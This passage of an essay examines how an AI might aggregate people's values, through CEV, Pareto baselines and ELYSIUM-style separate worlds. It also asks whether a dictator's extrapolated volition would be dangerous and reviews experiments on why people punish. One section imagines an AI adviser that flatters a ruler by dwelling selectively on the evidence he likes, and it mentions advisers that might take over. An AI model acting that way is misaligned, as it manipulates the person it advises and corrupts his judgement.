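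Cederborg thinks an AI with this rule would no longer be doing what a group wants, so it wouldn't be a version of CEV. A commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good* doubted that CEV has to put the group first. He described a possible version that works like private homes and countries, with each person's values counting for more inside their own boundaries. This could protect a survivor in her own house, but the ruler would want his values to count for more throughout the palace.

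### Leaving nobody worse off

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Davidad, an AI researcher, wants powerful AI to begin with limited tasks, such as preventing catastrophes or supplying clean water, and its plans to come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. He also proposed bargaining from the random-dictator baseline, which Cederborg objected favours spoilers. Davidad replied that the person drawn by lot would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. That would rule out hurting heretics, who would end up worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

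This stops the ruler from using the AI to hurt people, but it also protects what he already has. In a world with no superintelligence he presumably keeps his palace and his office, so the AI may not remove him unless it offers him something he likes at least as well. A superintelligence could make him better off than he had ever been, perhaps by offering him a much longer life on a beautiful island and a promise that no court will ever try him.

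Survivors who believe that the ruler deserves prison could veto giving him the island, because it would leave them worse off by their own standards. Each side can then block what the other wants. The AI could still improve the water supply if the ruler doesn't object to the survivors having clean water.

Davidad asks that a plan improve people's well-being and also be an improvement by their own standards. The ruler's well-being might be no worse in a pleasant flat without an army. But by his own standards he would have lost almost everything, so the plan would fail the second requirement.

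The "no superintelligence" baseline is a forecast of what would happen to the ruler if no superintelligence were built. If the survivors were going to overthrow and imprison him next spring, quiet exile would be better for him than that baseline. He therefore has a reason to make his rule look permanent before anyone makes the forecast, for instance by arresting the people most likely to rebel.

Cederborg argues that with billions of people no action would qualify, because two people can be enough to rule out every action. He imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to hurting heretics but disagree about who the heretics are, so that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Gregg or Jeff would then see any improvement in anyone's life as making things worse. Each would also object to the mere existence of an AI that lets heretics go unpunished.

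The logic is sound, but it requires Gregg and Jeff to be extraordinarily stubborn. Cederborg says that no bribe can move them, not even more influence over the far future. Perhaps none of eight billion people would be that stubborn after extrapolation, but it would be rash to build a superintelligence whose usefulness depended on that.

Consulting fewer people can endanger those left out. Cederborg gives the example of Bob, who considers half of humanity heretics, and Dave, who wants the average life to go as well as possible. If only those two have to agree, the AI can make the heretics' lives much worse, as long as it improves other lives enough to raise the average. Suppose that only the ruler and one bystander like Dave had to agree among the hundred people. A plan that took 10 units of well-being from each of the 30 survivors and gave 5 to each of the other 70 people would raise the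 average by half a unit, and both might accept it.

Cederborg proposes adding the consent rule. Gregg's and Jeff's objections would then no longer count, because they are about other people. But the ruler would keep his veto over losing the palace, because that objection is about himself. The survivors would lose their veto over the island, because their objection is about him. Survivors who want him to get what he deserves would do worse under the two rules together than under either alone.

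### A world for everyone

Yampolskiy (2019) treats combining people's values as a second task, after the AI has learned what each person values. Giving people separate worlds would avoid most of the second task. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests giving each person an AI advocate, which would build them a personal utopia according to their extrapolated volition. People could pool their resources to live together. The baseline rules would include "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. Advocates could create new people, as long as those people enthusiastically consented to being created.

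If each of the hundred gets an equal share, the ruler can no longer reach the survivors, so those who wanted only protection have it. He loses his power over real people, but he can have a new palace with subjects designed to enjoy obeying him. Roko expects most people to want a world with themselves at the top, and he finds no clear boundary between consent and harm in such worlds. The 20 dead get no world, and nobody puts the ruler on trial or makes him admit what he did.

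This would also be difficult to change later. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* reports that Yudkowsky objects to starting with a separate CEV for each person because nobody could then rewrite the general procedure without violating somebody's individual CEV. Even if the other 99 people eventually agreed that there should have been a trial, they couldn't change the procedure without violating the ruler's CEV.

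Cederborg doubts that the rules would keep people safe. In his example, Bob's advocate hurts Steve without breaking a rule. Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so the advocate creates OldSteve, a mind that Steve would regard as a version of himself. OldSteve is glad to exist, and nobody tortures him, but he suffers horribly because of how his own mind works.

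Roko replied that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the advocates. Cederborg answered that he had already assumed perfect enforcement, and that the problem was what the rules permit. This particular gap is easy to close, but his larger claim is that a clever advocate who wants to hurt Steve will always find another. That is plausible if people write the rules once and for all. Roko suggested that AIs could help negotiate the rules, which might reduce the advocates' advantage over the people writing them.

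He also suggested a "cosmic block" that would let someone stop other worlds from knowing about her, except through specified checks such as whether torture is happening. This seems to mean deleting her from the memories of people who already know her. A survivor might be delighted to have the ruler forget her. But the ruler could also block the survivors, escaping accountability by making them forget who tortured them. Cederborg points out that a thorough deletion would also have to remove every conversation about the deleted person. A woman whose brother died in the ruler's prison might then remember his funeral but not who killed him.

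Roko also suggested letting anyone stop a computation in another person's world by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would destroy both amounts. He meant the loss to be large enough to make people negotiate. But if the 30 survivors each gave up a thirtieth of their share, they could shut down the ruler's entire world, including him. This is the only part of the scheme that lets them punish him, and their only options are to leave him alone or to destroy some or all of his world.

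The ruler's camp could use it too. Ten people with ten shares could disenfranchise nine survivors and still have one share between them. Cederborg notes that this would be almost no sacrifice for people who had little use for the other nine shares. He adds that a 55% majority could destroy 90% of all resources to disenfranchise everyone else, then use the remainder to hurt them. Roko answered that the system should forbid threats.

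### Refusing to reward threats

Bargaining theorists have tried to design solutions, such as the ROSE value, in which threats bring no advantage. The general idea is that nobody should get a better deal because he could do harm that he wouldn't otherwise want to do.

Suppose the ruler who threatens to burn the capital values keeping his palace at 10, exile at 0 and a burnt capital at −5, while the survivors value a burnt capital at −100. If they believe he will burn it unless he keeps the palace, they may well give in. A threat-resistant rule is based on what he would do if burning the capital could not change anyone's mind. He would go into exile, because he prefers 0 to −5. The survivors can therefore bargain as if he could not burn the capital.

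If he valued the burnt capital at 5 instead, then without a deal he would rather burn it than go peacefully, even if that changed no one's mind. A rule that disregards only tactical threats would therefore leave the fire in the calculation, and the survivors would still give up a lot to prevent it.

Threat resistance adds little protection against sincere spoilers. Cederborg made a similar point to Roko about banning threats, noting that the people in his examples would carry out the harm anyway. Threat resistance also adds little to parliamentary CEV, where delegates who can't bluff already have no use for tactical threats.

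A fallback in which a sincere spoiler lacks the means to do harm would help protect others from him. A powerless hermit already lacks those means, so it is enough that nothing happens if the talks fail. For an armed ruler, the fallback would also have to take away his army, and he would call that a threat.

The survivors could face the same accusation. Suppose they work in the ruler's mines and refuse to continue unless he stands trial. Their strike harms both sides and looks like extortion if the fallback is that they keep working, but they are only declining a deal if the fallback is that they owe him nothing. A threat-resistant rule can't classify the strike until somebody has decided what the survivors owed him before it.

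Victims may not gain much by sincerely refusing to bargain. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg describes fanatics with a sacred rule against negotiating. Because they would never trade their votes, they would have no direct influence on the outcome of parliamentary CEV unless the talks deadlocked in a very specific way. A survivor who refused on principle to bargain with her torturer would have no more influence than the fanatics.

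## Whether a dictator's extrapolated wishes would be dangerous

All these protections depend on the AI's builders wanting them. If the ruler controls the AI, he can have it extrapolate only his volition, which then determines what happens to the other 99 people. They have no delegates, no vetoes and no say over wishes about them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this would probably turn out better than most people expect. He makes the case in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), a short post that he says he wrote quickly. (As a commenter points out, one person has only an extrapolated volition, and "coherent" mainly refers to combining many people's.)

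### Habryka's argument

Habryka imagines Putin with everything he wants, no need to cling to power, the ability to make himself wiser, and the answer to any question he asks. He thinks the vast majority of humans, including bad ones, would want a world full of flourishing people under such conditions. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values very far from ours under the same conditions, and allows that humans may diverge from each other too.

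Habryka's main reason comes from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers survive. A ruler who depends on a small group of backers has to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress everyone else, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. If the ruler among the hundred killed his 20 victims only because they might have overthrown him, an AI that made him perfectly safe would remove his reason for killing anyone else.

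Habryka adds that dictators have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty much like other people's. He also thinks that nations exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, because people reach the top mostly through competence. By that standard, about ten of the hundred people would be at least as bad as the ruler. Habryka is ranking dispositions, and most people never get the power to do what the ruler did, so the ranking can seem lenient towards a man who has killed 20 people.

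He also considers suffering that nobody specifically wants, as in factory farming. An ideal process for making meat would grow fat and muscle without a cow that could feel anything, and he expects that most things a powerful AI designed for a purpose would also be unable to feel. If suffering did turn out to be useful, he thinks even a tiny concern for others would be enough for the ruler to avoid it.

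Habryka takes the case of revenge most seriously. A ruler who hates a man called Bob could keep him on the old Earth and torture him forever, and do the same to thousands of other enemies. Habryka agrees this would be bad but thinks the good in the rest of the cosmos would outweigh it. To make the future bad overall, the ruler would have to create new victims on a vast scale, such as trillions of copies of Bob, and Habryka expects very few people to want that.

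"Not that bad" is therefore a judgement about total wellbeing. Suppose the ruler filled the galaxies with a trillion happy people and tortured his 30 surviving victims for ever. The victims would be about one person in 33 billion, so the total might look excellent, but they would be far better off if a misaligned AI had killed everyone. Total wellbeing therefore can't tell us whether the victims could accept the outcome.

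Even the total amount of happiness depends on whether the ruler wants the happy strangers to exist. The commenter Thane Ruthenis suggests that a very selfish dictator might leave most of the galaxies unused and keep only a small circle of people, who would live and die at his whim. The terror would then be on about the same scale as the happiness. Habryka replies that nearly everyone wants children, and wants those children to have children, so people would eventually fill the cosmos.

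### Compared with what?

Habryka would rather have a future based on Putin's extrapolated volition than one based on that of a random non-human mammal, or of a current language model such as Claude or ChatGPT. He means a model with no human supervising it and nobody to defer to. He thinks today's models, which do defer to people, have a decent chance of handing the future back to someone. He would also prefer the future based on Putin's volition to an empty one.

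Ruthenis would choose extinction. The disagreement is partly about how likely a terrible result is and partly about how terrible it could be. As with the spoilers in the parliament, let an empty future be worth 0 and Putin's future either 1 or −H, where H measures the severity of the bad case. Habryka says his arguments make him at least 90% confident about Putin in particular. If the remaining 10% were all the bad case, Putin's future would be worth 0.9 − 0.1H, which is better than an empty future only if H is below 9. Much of that 10% might be mediocre rather than terrible, though. Habryka puts the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3%, and using that figure for the bad case raises the limit on H to about 32.

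Yudkowsky's spoilers example assumed an H of 100. If that value is right, even a 3% chance of hell is too high. Another commenter would prefer no future at all to a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. He would accept some trade-off for the sake of people who already exist, but Bob alone could be enough to decide the question for him.

The comparison matters in practice because people often argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, even if that means taking less care over safety. Habryka objects that the race is "much better to be won by someone, rather than no one". To see how much this matters, suppose that victory for your side is worth 1 and a misaligned AI is worth 0. If you go slowly, there is a 10% chance of misalignment, and if the AI is aligned, you and your rival are equally likely to win. If you race, the chance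 of misalignment rises to 40%, but if the AI is aligned, you win four times out of five.

| What the rival's victory is worth | Going slowly | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (nearly as good as yours) | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 0 (no better than a misaligned AI) | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| −1 (as bad as yours is good) | 0 | 0.36 |

With these invented numbers, going slowly is better whenever the rival's victory is worth more than about 0.09. Anyone defending the race therefore has to believe that the rival would produce an almost worthless future or worse, which Habryka doubts. His argument is more persuasive here than as a general reassurance about dictators, because it only requires that the rival not be dreadful.

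It could also encourage the rival, because a ruler who hears that everyone else could live with his victory has less reason to fear that they would try to stop him. Habryka sees this danger and doesn't want to hand the future to whoever races fastest. He suggests it might be right to commit to destroying everything rather than surrender it to whoever took the worst risks with humanity, but only if that person had really made disaster more likely. He still wants broad representation in any extrapolation, partly to avoid arms races.

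### If he wants people to suffer

Ruthenis's main objection is that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake. Terrorising someone gives a different kind of pleasure from being admired, so a ruler who wants that pleasure has a reason to be a tyrant even when he is perfectly safe. Knowing more wouldn't necessarily change what he wants, just as it wouldn't change what the ideally coherent Caligula wants. Another commenter thinks that people who enjoy torture would find depth and beauty in it and want to invent new kinds, much as other people want new kinds of art. Their cruelty would then grow with their resources. Habryka accepts that this would be a much harder case, but considers such people extremely rare.

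A third commenter proposes testing a wish by asking whether the person would still want the thing if it gave them no pleasure. People stop watching films they don't enjoy, but parents keep looking after their children even when it is miserable. He thinks people dominate others for pleasure, as they watch films, so a superintelligence could give the tyrant the feeling without any victims. Habryka doubts this because the same reasoning could turn nearly every wish into a wish for pleasure. The commenter himself isn't confident enough in his view to risk the world on it.

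If the test does work, the sadist may be easier to satisfy than someone who hates Bob. The sadist might accept a convincing puppet, but the hater wants Bob himself to suffer. One commenter imagines a hater who already has Bob in the greatest possible pain, is furious that it isn't more, and can only keep making more copies of Bob. This looks to Habryka like a compulsion that most people would want to be rid of once they thought about it.

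A fanatic may want people to suffer without taking pleasure in it. Habryka expects that nearly everyone would stop believing in hell if they knew everything. Ruthenis replies that a zealot may have started by wanting sinners to burn because God wants it, and then come to see their burning as part of a just world. He could then stop believing in God and still want sinners to burn, and the AI would have given him the power to burn them.

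David Althaus, a researcher on long-term risks, similarly argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people's values might be incompatible with an excellent future even after idealisation, so building an AI that faithfully does what people want might not be enough. The two sources are malevolence, meaning traits such as sadism and spite, and ideological fanaticism. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a longer post, fanatics are certain about facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means.

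A comment under that post contrasts fanatics with ["pure conquerors"], who only want to rule.

Conquerors have no reason of their own to torture anyone forever, and the commenter expects them to be open, at least in principle, to reflection and compromise. Habryka's optimism seems reasonable if the ruler among the hundred is a conqueror, but much less so if he is one of the nine in his camp who sincerely believe that the survivors are heretics.

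Althaus also thinks fanaticism may matter more as people become richer. Many political disputes today are about means, such as how to create jobs, and abundance could end them. Disputes about what is worth wanting in itself would remain, and fanatics may allow no change or trade.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a simplified version of Yudkowsky's outlook, which he has doubts about, in which people can improve their own minds without limit. Today someone might argue that Abraham Lincoln should be president because he is wiser than you. If you and Lincoln could both become as wise as possible, that argument would lose most of its force, and the main remaining difference between you would be what each of you cares about. The same would apply to the ruler and his victims. Extrapolation would make him as well informed as any of them, so what he cares about would matter even more.

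In another essay, which Althaus quotes, Carlsmith asks whether people differ so much at heart that they would still want different things after reflection. The answer matters most when the AI extrapolates only the ruler's wishes, because nobody else's wishes can then counter an unusual one.

### What a ruler's record can show

The estimates in this debate are mostly guesses. Habryka bases his figures of the 90th percentile and 3% on his general reading about powerful people, and he suspects that many reports of sadism among them originated as propaganda. An opposing commenter says he knows many people who won scholarships for "leadership potential" and who relish crushing others' wills. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns ambitious students, and relishing victory in a boardroom or a sports match is different from wanting to torture people.

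Cruel people could easily be more common among rulers than in the general population, even if most rulers are not cruel. Suppose that one person in 100 would still want others to suffer after reflection, and that such people were ten times as likely as anyone else to become rulers. They would then make up about 9% of rulers. That fits Habryka's claim that such rulers are a small minority, but a 9% chance of getting one is still a frightening risk to take with the whole future.

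Ruthenis thinks the climb to power selects mainly for callousness, because a man who doesn't mind hurting rivals has an advantage whether or not he enjoys it. This makes indifference a more likely danger than sadism. Another commenter argues that competence and cruelty are hard to separate in a dictator, because much of his skill lies in stopping rivals from organising. Stalin's paranoia, for example, helped him prevent a coup.

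If dictators were cruel only because they are under pressure, they should become milder once they are secure. A commenter says that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. That counts against Habryka's view, though not decisively. A dictator with no visible rivals may still fear a plot, and neither Stalin nor the Kims had the extra knowledge and wisdom that extrapolation would supply.

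Habryka also argues that fanatics rarely hold high office, because winning such competitive positions requires a mind that works well. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. At the least, regimes where fanaticism was widespread have taken and kept power. It doesn't follow that each leader would have kept his beliefs after reflection, since an opportunist can lead fanatics.

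Some acts in a ruler's biography are better evidence of his wishes than others. Suppose he had a rival general shot. He would have wanted the general dead for his own safety, whatever he felt about the killing. If he then had the general's brother, who knew nothing and threatened nobody, tortured in secret, neither safety nor deterrence would explain it. Gratuitous, hidden cruelty is therefore better evidence of a wish to hurt than many useful killings. But biographers are least likely to discover hidden acts, and a hostile government is most likely to invent them.

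A personality test might show that a man lacks sympathy or enjoys humiliating people, but not whether he would want to stay that way if he could choose. Fred hated Steve and wished he didn't, while someone else with the same score might be proud of his hatred. Men who are cruel at thirty may usually still be cruel at seventy, but they spent those forty years with enemies, bad information and the same brain. We can infer little from that about what they would be like after a thousand years with none of these.

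### If he never reflects

All of this assumes that the ruler goes through with the extrapolation. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thinks there is a good chance that Putin would not use new technology for deep reflection. People dislike changing their minds and may not listen to an AI that implies they have done wrong. Someone else suggests that narcissists in particular would find reflection painful and instead surround themselves with increasingly extravagant admiration, believing that they were reflecting deeply on how much they deserved it.

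Habryka finds it hard to imagine Putin staying the same over long periods. Putin understands the value of information and intelligence, presumably doesn't want to die, and could take centuries to gain more of both. Habryka doubts that Putin would ever choose to become less intelligent again, so staying the same would take deliberate effort.

The reply is that a man can become much cleverer without questioning what he wants. The ruler might ask the AI to cure his diseases, sharpen his memory and explain physics, and never ask whether he should have tortured anyone. He might even have a good reason, by his present values, to avoid the question, because he might give up his palace if those values changed.

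Habryka concedes that in most futures where Putin ends up in charge, what happens would probably be much stupider than carrying out Putin's extrapolated volition, and that the post is no argument against worrying about those futures. This greatly limits what the post shows about real dictators. A survivor deciding whether to resist the ruler's AI project would need to know what the ruler is likely to do with the AI, not only what he would do if he were wise.

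An unreflective ruler could be dangerous without being cruel. Dictators now need reasonably healthy soldiers, taxpayers and workers, but one commenter points out that a ruler whose AI does all the work would no longer have that reason to keep anyone fed. The ruler could dismiss even his nine enforcers. The same commenter expects that a ruler with so much to give would make people fantastically wealthy if he cared about them even slightly, and he thinks Putin cares at least that much about ethnic Russians. The 30 survivors' welfare would depend on whether the ruler cared at all about people he had tortured.

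### If flattery or fear steers the reflection

A ruler may also reflect at length and still reach a bad result because something biased the process. One commenter thinks that because dictators are used to flatterers, a dictator might ignore good advice and do something bold that harms his own interests, even if his AI advisers really were trying to help him. He expects the AI advisers to be worse than this in practice, and supposes that Habryka would then treat them as misaligned AIs that might take over anyway.

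But a flattering AI needn't take over to do harm. Suppose the ruler asks whether the 20 people he killed were really plotting against him. They weren't, but the AI has learned that he dislikes having his judgement doubted, so it dwells on the two who once complained about him. He leaves better informed about those two and more confident that he was right. After a thousand such conversations, he might sincerely say that he had thought everything over.

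The dictator might also bias the process himself to avoid changing. A commenter describes a man who hates Bob and realises that Bob would suffer less if he stopped. The man sees this as a reason to keep hating Bob, so he plans his reflection to protect his hatred. A fanatic who fears becoming an apostate could protect his faith in the same way.

The order of events then matters a great deal. If the ruler first learns that the plot against him never existed, his hatred of the survivors may fade before he thinks of protecting it. But if he can edit his own mind first, he may make the hatred permanent, so that learning the truth later cannot change him. An extrapolation could supply the knowledge first or forbid such editing, but the ruler would have to agree to it.

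A commenter who has worked on proposals for CEV makes a related complaint. He says the standard description isn't a mathematical definition, and that every definition he knows of amounts to running a simulation for a long time. The simulated person might go mad or turn into something without human values. Habryka replies that such a flaw wouldn't be a reason to expect Putin in particular to do worse than anyone else. That is a fair point about Putin, but it doesn't settle whether the result would be better than nothing. The commenter adds that someone would still have to persuade the dictator to accept a good procedure.

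Even a good procedure leaves some choices to the person. In one commenter's example, a man values the feeling of heat in his mouth without knowing that hot soup and chilli are different things. When he learns the difference, he could go on valuing the temperature, the spice, both or neither, and the procedure has to leave that choice to him. Habryka says that Putin probably loves adoration and respect, neither of which requires anyone to suffer. The ruler may also love being respected, without having considered how much of that respect is admiration and how much is fear. Once he sees the difference, he could decide that he wanted only the admiration, or that he had liked the fear all along. His decision would affect the 30 survivors, but the AI would not consult them.

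## Experiments on whether the wish to punish survives knowledge and reflection

No one can test in advance whether reflection would lead the ruler to give up being feared, but psychologists have tested small parts of the process on ordinary people who want to punish someone. They have given these people information, let them take revenge, presented them with arguments against free will, and brought them face to face with offenders. If extrapolation shrinks vengeful wishes, as Yudkowsky hopes, those wishes should begin to weaken in these experiments.

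These experiments can show only the beginning of what extrapolation would do to the wish to punish. Most of the laboratory studies used students, lasted under an hour and changed one thing at a time, whereas extrapolation would change a great deal at once. Several report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. At an effect size of 0.8, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 71 times in 100. At 0.2, this happens about 56 times in 100, which is close to the 50 expected by chance.

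### If everyone were already safe

One experiment used a case roughly like that of the harmless rapist on his island. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, asked 46 students to sentence a man who had beaten another man to death. He would first spend two years in a treatment that was almost certain to stop him offending again. Prosecution and defence also agreed that holding him any longer would deter nobody else. The students chose his further punishment on a seven-point scale from nothing to life in prison.

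The experiment was about free will, but the control group, who read a neutral passage first, is more useful here. Their average answer was 3.96 on a scale where 4 meant ten more years in prison. They knew the man was harmless, as a survivor would under Yudkowsky's first condition, and most of them evidently wanted something more than protection. Some may have privately doubted the treatment, though none said so. The ten years may also partly express condemnation.

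In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson varied the crime instead. (Kevin Carlsmith, a psychologist, is not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.) They reasoned that someone who wants to deter crime should punish more heavily when a crime is hard to detect, to make up for the offenders who get away, or when the newspapers will report the sentence. Someone who wants to give an offender what he deserves should ignore both and consider how bad the act was. In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students recommended a punishment from 1 (not at all severe) to 7 (extremely severe).

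| | Less blameworthy act | More blameworthy act |
|---|---|---|
| Little need to deter others | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Great need to deter others | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The need for deterrence made almost no difference. The gap between the worse and milder acts is less decisive than it looks, because in most versions the worse act was dumping toxic waste and the milder one was embezzlement, and even someone who punished only to deter might try harder to prevent the dumping. But one version kept the crime the same and changed only the motive. An embezzler who gave the money to underpaid factory workers received a score of 3.7, and one who spent it on gambling debts and a lavish lifestyle received 4.5.

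A second experiment makes it less likely that the students were trying to deter crime but were bad at it. After 96 students had given their own sentence, the researchers explained both theories and asked them to sentence again under each. Their own sentences averaged 3.8 and their desert sentences 3.7, but their deterrence sentences rose to 4.8, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. People also did not seem to be trying to keep dangerous offenders off the streets. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), the same three researchers found that sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence and did not change with the chance that the offender would reoffend.

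So if an AI guaranteed everyone's safety, it would remove a reason for prison that hardly affected these students' sentences. But the students had nothing to fear from an imaginary embezzler. Fear is probably a much larger part of why a survivor wants the ruler locked up, so her demand could shrink much more than theirs.

### What people believe about their own motives

The man who campaigned against green shoes gave up when he saw a printout of his emotions, and people who punish might be just as surprised by theirs. In the third experiment in *Why Do We Punish?*, 351 students read about embezzlement at a company and rated how much it should spend on catching the culprit (4.2 out of 7) and on preventing similar crimes (5.5). Yet the sentences they gave him depended only on how wicked his motive was and, again, not on how hard the crime was to detect.

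Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. He told Science News, "People don't seem to know why they punish."

People may still wish to punish after learning that their reason for it was mistaken. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson cite a 1983 study by Ellsworth and Ross of people who defended capital punishment as a deterrent. Strong evidence that it does not deter crime did not change their support for it. This gives some reason to doubt that the long talk about the Capulets would work, since it is also an argument about consequences.

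The psychologist Michael McCullough disagrees about the motive. In *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), he argues that the goal of revenge is deterrence, and that once we understand this, institutions could satisfy the wish for revenge by other means. Both views could be right if the wish exists because it deters people, much as hunger exists because it keeps us fed. Learning about nutrition doesn't make a hungry person less hungry, and a survivor might still want the ruler punished after learning that her anger serves to deter.

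The green shoes case also depends on the man being ashamed of his bitterness. When the 351 students rated the two theories directly, they rated desert 5.4 out of 7 and deterrence 4.7. If such a person read in a printout that she mainly wanted the embezzler to get what he deserved, she could reply that this was a good reason. None of these experiments showed people their own motives and then let them choose a sentence again, which would be the closest test of Yudkowsky's third condition.

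### What revenge feels like afterwards

If revenge is disappointing, as opening box A would be for Fred, a survivor who knew this in advance might stop wanting it. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested this idea in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), using an investment game with 48 students. Each student started with a dollar and believed that the other three players were students too. In each round, players could put money into a common pot, which grew by 40% before being split equally. One player, which was really a computer program, urged the others to invest and then stopped investing. It finished with $5.59, while the average student had $2.51.

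The researchers then let some students punish her. They could pay 5 cents for every 15 cents they took from her, and 14 out of 15 did. Another group never heard that punishment was possible, and a third group predicted how they would feel if they could punish. A later experiment with 75 students added a group who saw another player punish.

| | First game | Later game |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish her themselves | 3.52 | 3.74 |
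| Saw another player punish her | – | 4.33 |
| Never heard of punishment | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Predicted how punishing her would feel | 4.53 | 4.43 |

*Average mood on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.*

In both games, the students who could punish felt worse than those who had never heard of the option, by a little over 1.1 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, although each group had only about 15 people. Ten minutes after the first game, the punishers were also thinking about the free rider more than the others were (4.33 against 2.67 on a seven-point scale). Their brooding and low mood seemed to prolong each other.

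The punishers in the first game didn't learn this from experience, since every one of them thought they would have felt worse without the chance to punish. An AI that extrapolated their volition would therefore have to let them compare the outcomes of punishing and not punishing, because letting them take revenge and live with it would not be enough.

Some revenge seems to be an attempt to feel better. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an experiment by Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips in which angry people who believed in letting anger out were more aggressive than those who didn't. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them a pill that would supposedly freeze their mood. This resembles the test suggested in the argument about Putin, of asking whether someone would still want a thing that gave him no pleasure. At least part of these people's wish for revenge failed that test.

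The mood results are harder to apply to the 30 survivors. The contented students didn't know that they could have punished anyone, whereas a survivor would know that the AI could punish the ruler and had chosen not to. She might brood over that more than over a punishment. If the AI did punish him, she would be like the students who watched, whose mood did not differ significantly from that of the students who never heard of punishment. The finding is mainly evidence against taking revenge personally, which nobody would need to do under CEV.

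The stakes in the game were also only a few dollars. The article opens with the murder of 32 people at Virginia Tech, and with a woman who wrote that executing her child's killer would give her a satisfaction that was far from temporary. We can't tell from the game whether she was wrong. McCullough thinks successful revenge can be as exhilarating as winning the Super Bowl. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* suggests that taking revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour even though it makes people feel worse. A survivor might accept feeling worse if she also stopped planning the killer's death.

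Reflection might change how much revenge someone wants without removing the wish. According to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, people particularly enjoy stories in which the revenge matches the original wrong in kind and severity. When they take revenge themselves, they may go further than that. *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had received electric shocks from a partner tended to give back more than they got. Someone who wanted matching revenge and saw that she was about to exceed it would have a reason to ask for less.

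### Arguments against free will

If nobody deserves to suffer, as Pereboom argues, a better-informed survivor might drop a retributive preference. Shariff and colleagues tried to produce a small version of this change. Before sentencing the killer, half of their 46 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that rejected free will. Those who read it averaged 2.91 on the sentencing scale, or roughly five more years in prison, while the control group gave roughly ten (effect size 0.82).

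In an experiment with 88 other students, the researchers used magazine-style articles about brain scans that never mentioned free will. Sentences fell from 3.83 to 3.10, an effect size of 0.45. Blame fell from 6.03 to 5.48 out of 7, so even the more lenient group thought the killer deserved a great deal of blame.

The last study most resembles education. Over a ten-week introductory neuroscience course, the sentences students gave fell from 3.41 to 2.91. Geography students' sentences fell from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance. The neuroscience students who became more lenient were those who felt they had learned more about the brain, but their grades didn't predict the change.

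Later attempts have often failed to find the effect. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. (Jonathan Schooler co-wrote both this analysis and the 2014 paper.) The texts, statements and videos weakened belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations on average, though Crick's passage weakened it by only 0.17. But across the nine experiments that measured punishment, the average reduction was 0.15, with a margin of error from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. If the reduction is 0.15, someone who had seen a case against free will would be more lenient than someone from the control group about 54 times in 100.

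Small studies tended to find larger effects than big ones, which often happens when studies that find no effect go unpublished. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated effect on punishment fell to zero, though they warn that nine experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable. The effect was also no larger in the experiments that were shown to have changed people's beliefs.

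This evidence gives little reason to expect neuroscience to make survivors merciful, but it doesn't show that they would still want punishment if they were really convinced. Reading a few pages of Crick is very different from accepting Pereboom's argument after years of thought. Even within a session, the change in belief was smaller when researchers measured it at the end than when they measured it straight away.

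Some evidence points the other way. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* cites experiments by Walton and colleagues in which weakening people's belief in free will made them more forgiving and reduced hatred after a wrong. A correlation across countries is harder to interpret, because the wish to punish may strengthen belief in free will. *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* cites work by Clark and colleagues that found this effect. If so, a survivor's anger could affect how she judges Pereboom's argument, and an AI would have to decide whether to calm her before presenting it. Calming her first might help her think clearly, but it could also be too much like giving her a pill that makes her forgive.

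### What victims will accept instead

A victim who asks for an offender's suffering may want something she expects the suffering to bring, much as Fred asked for a box because he wanted a diamond. In laboratory experiments by the psychologists Mario Gollwitzer and Friederike Funk and their colleagues, people could punish someone who had treated them unfairly, and then received a message from the offender. Punishing him was most satisfying when the message showed that he understood why he had been punished and had changed his attitude, and his loss alone was much less satisfying.

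This suggests that the survivors' apparent wish for revenge is partly a wish for acknowledgement. The experiments don't show that an apology could replace punishment, because the offender's message came after he had been punished. A ruler who apologises from his palace has given up nothing, so a survivor might reasonably doubt that he means it. An AI that could read his mind might settle that doubt.

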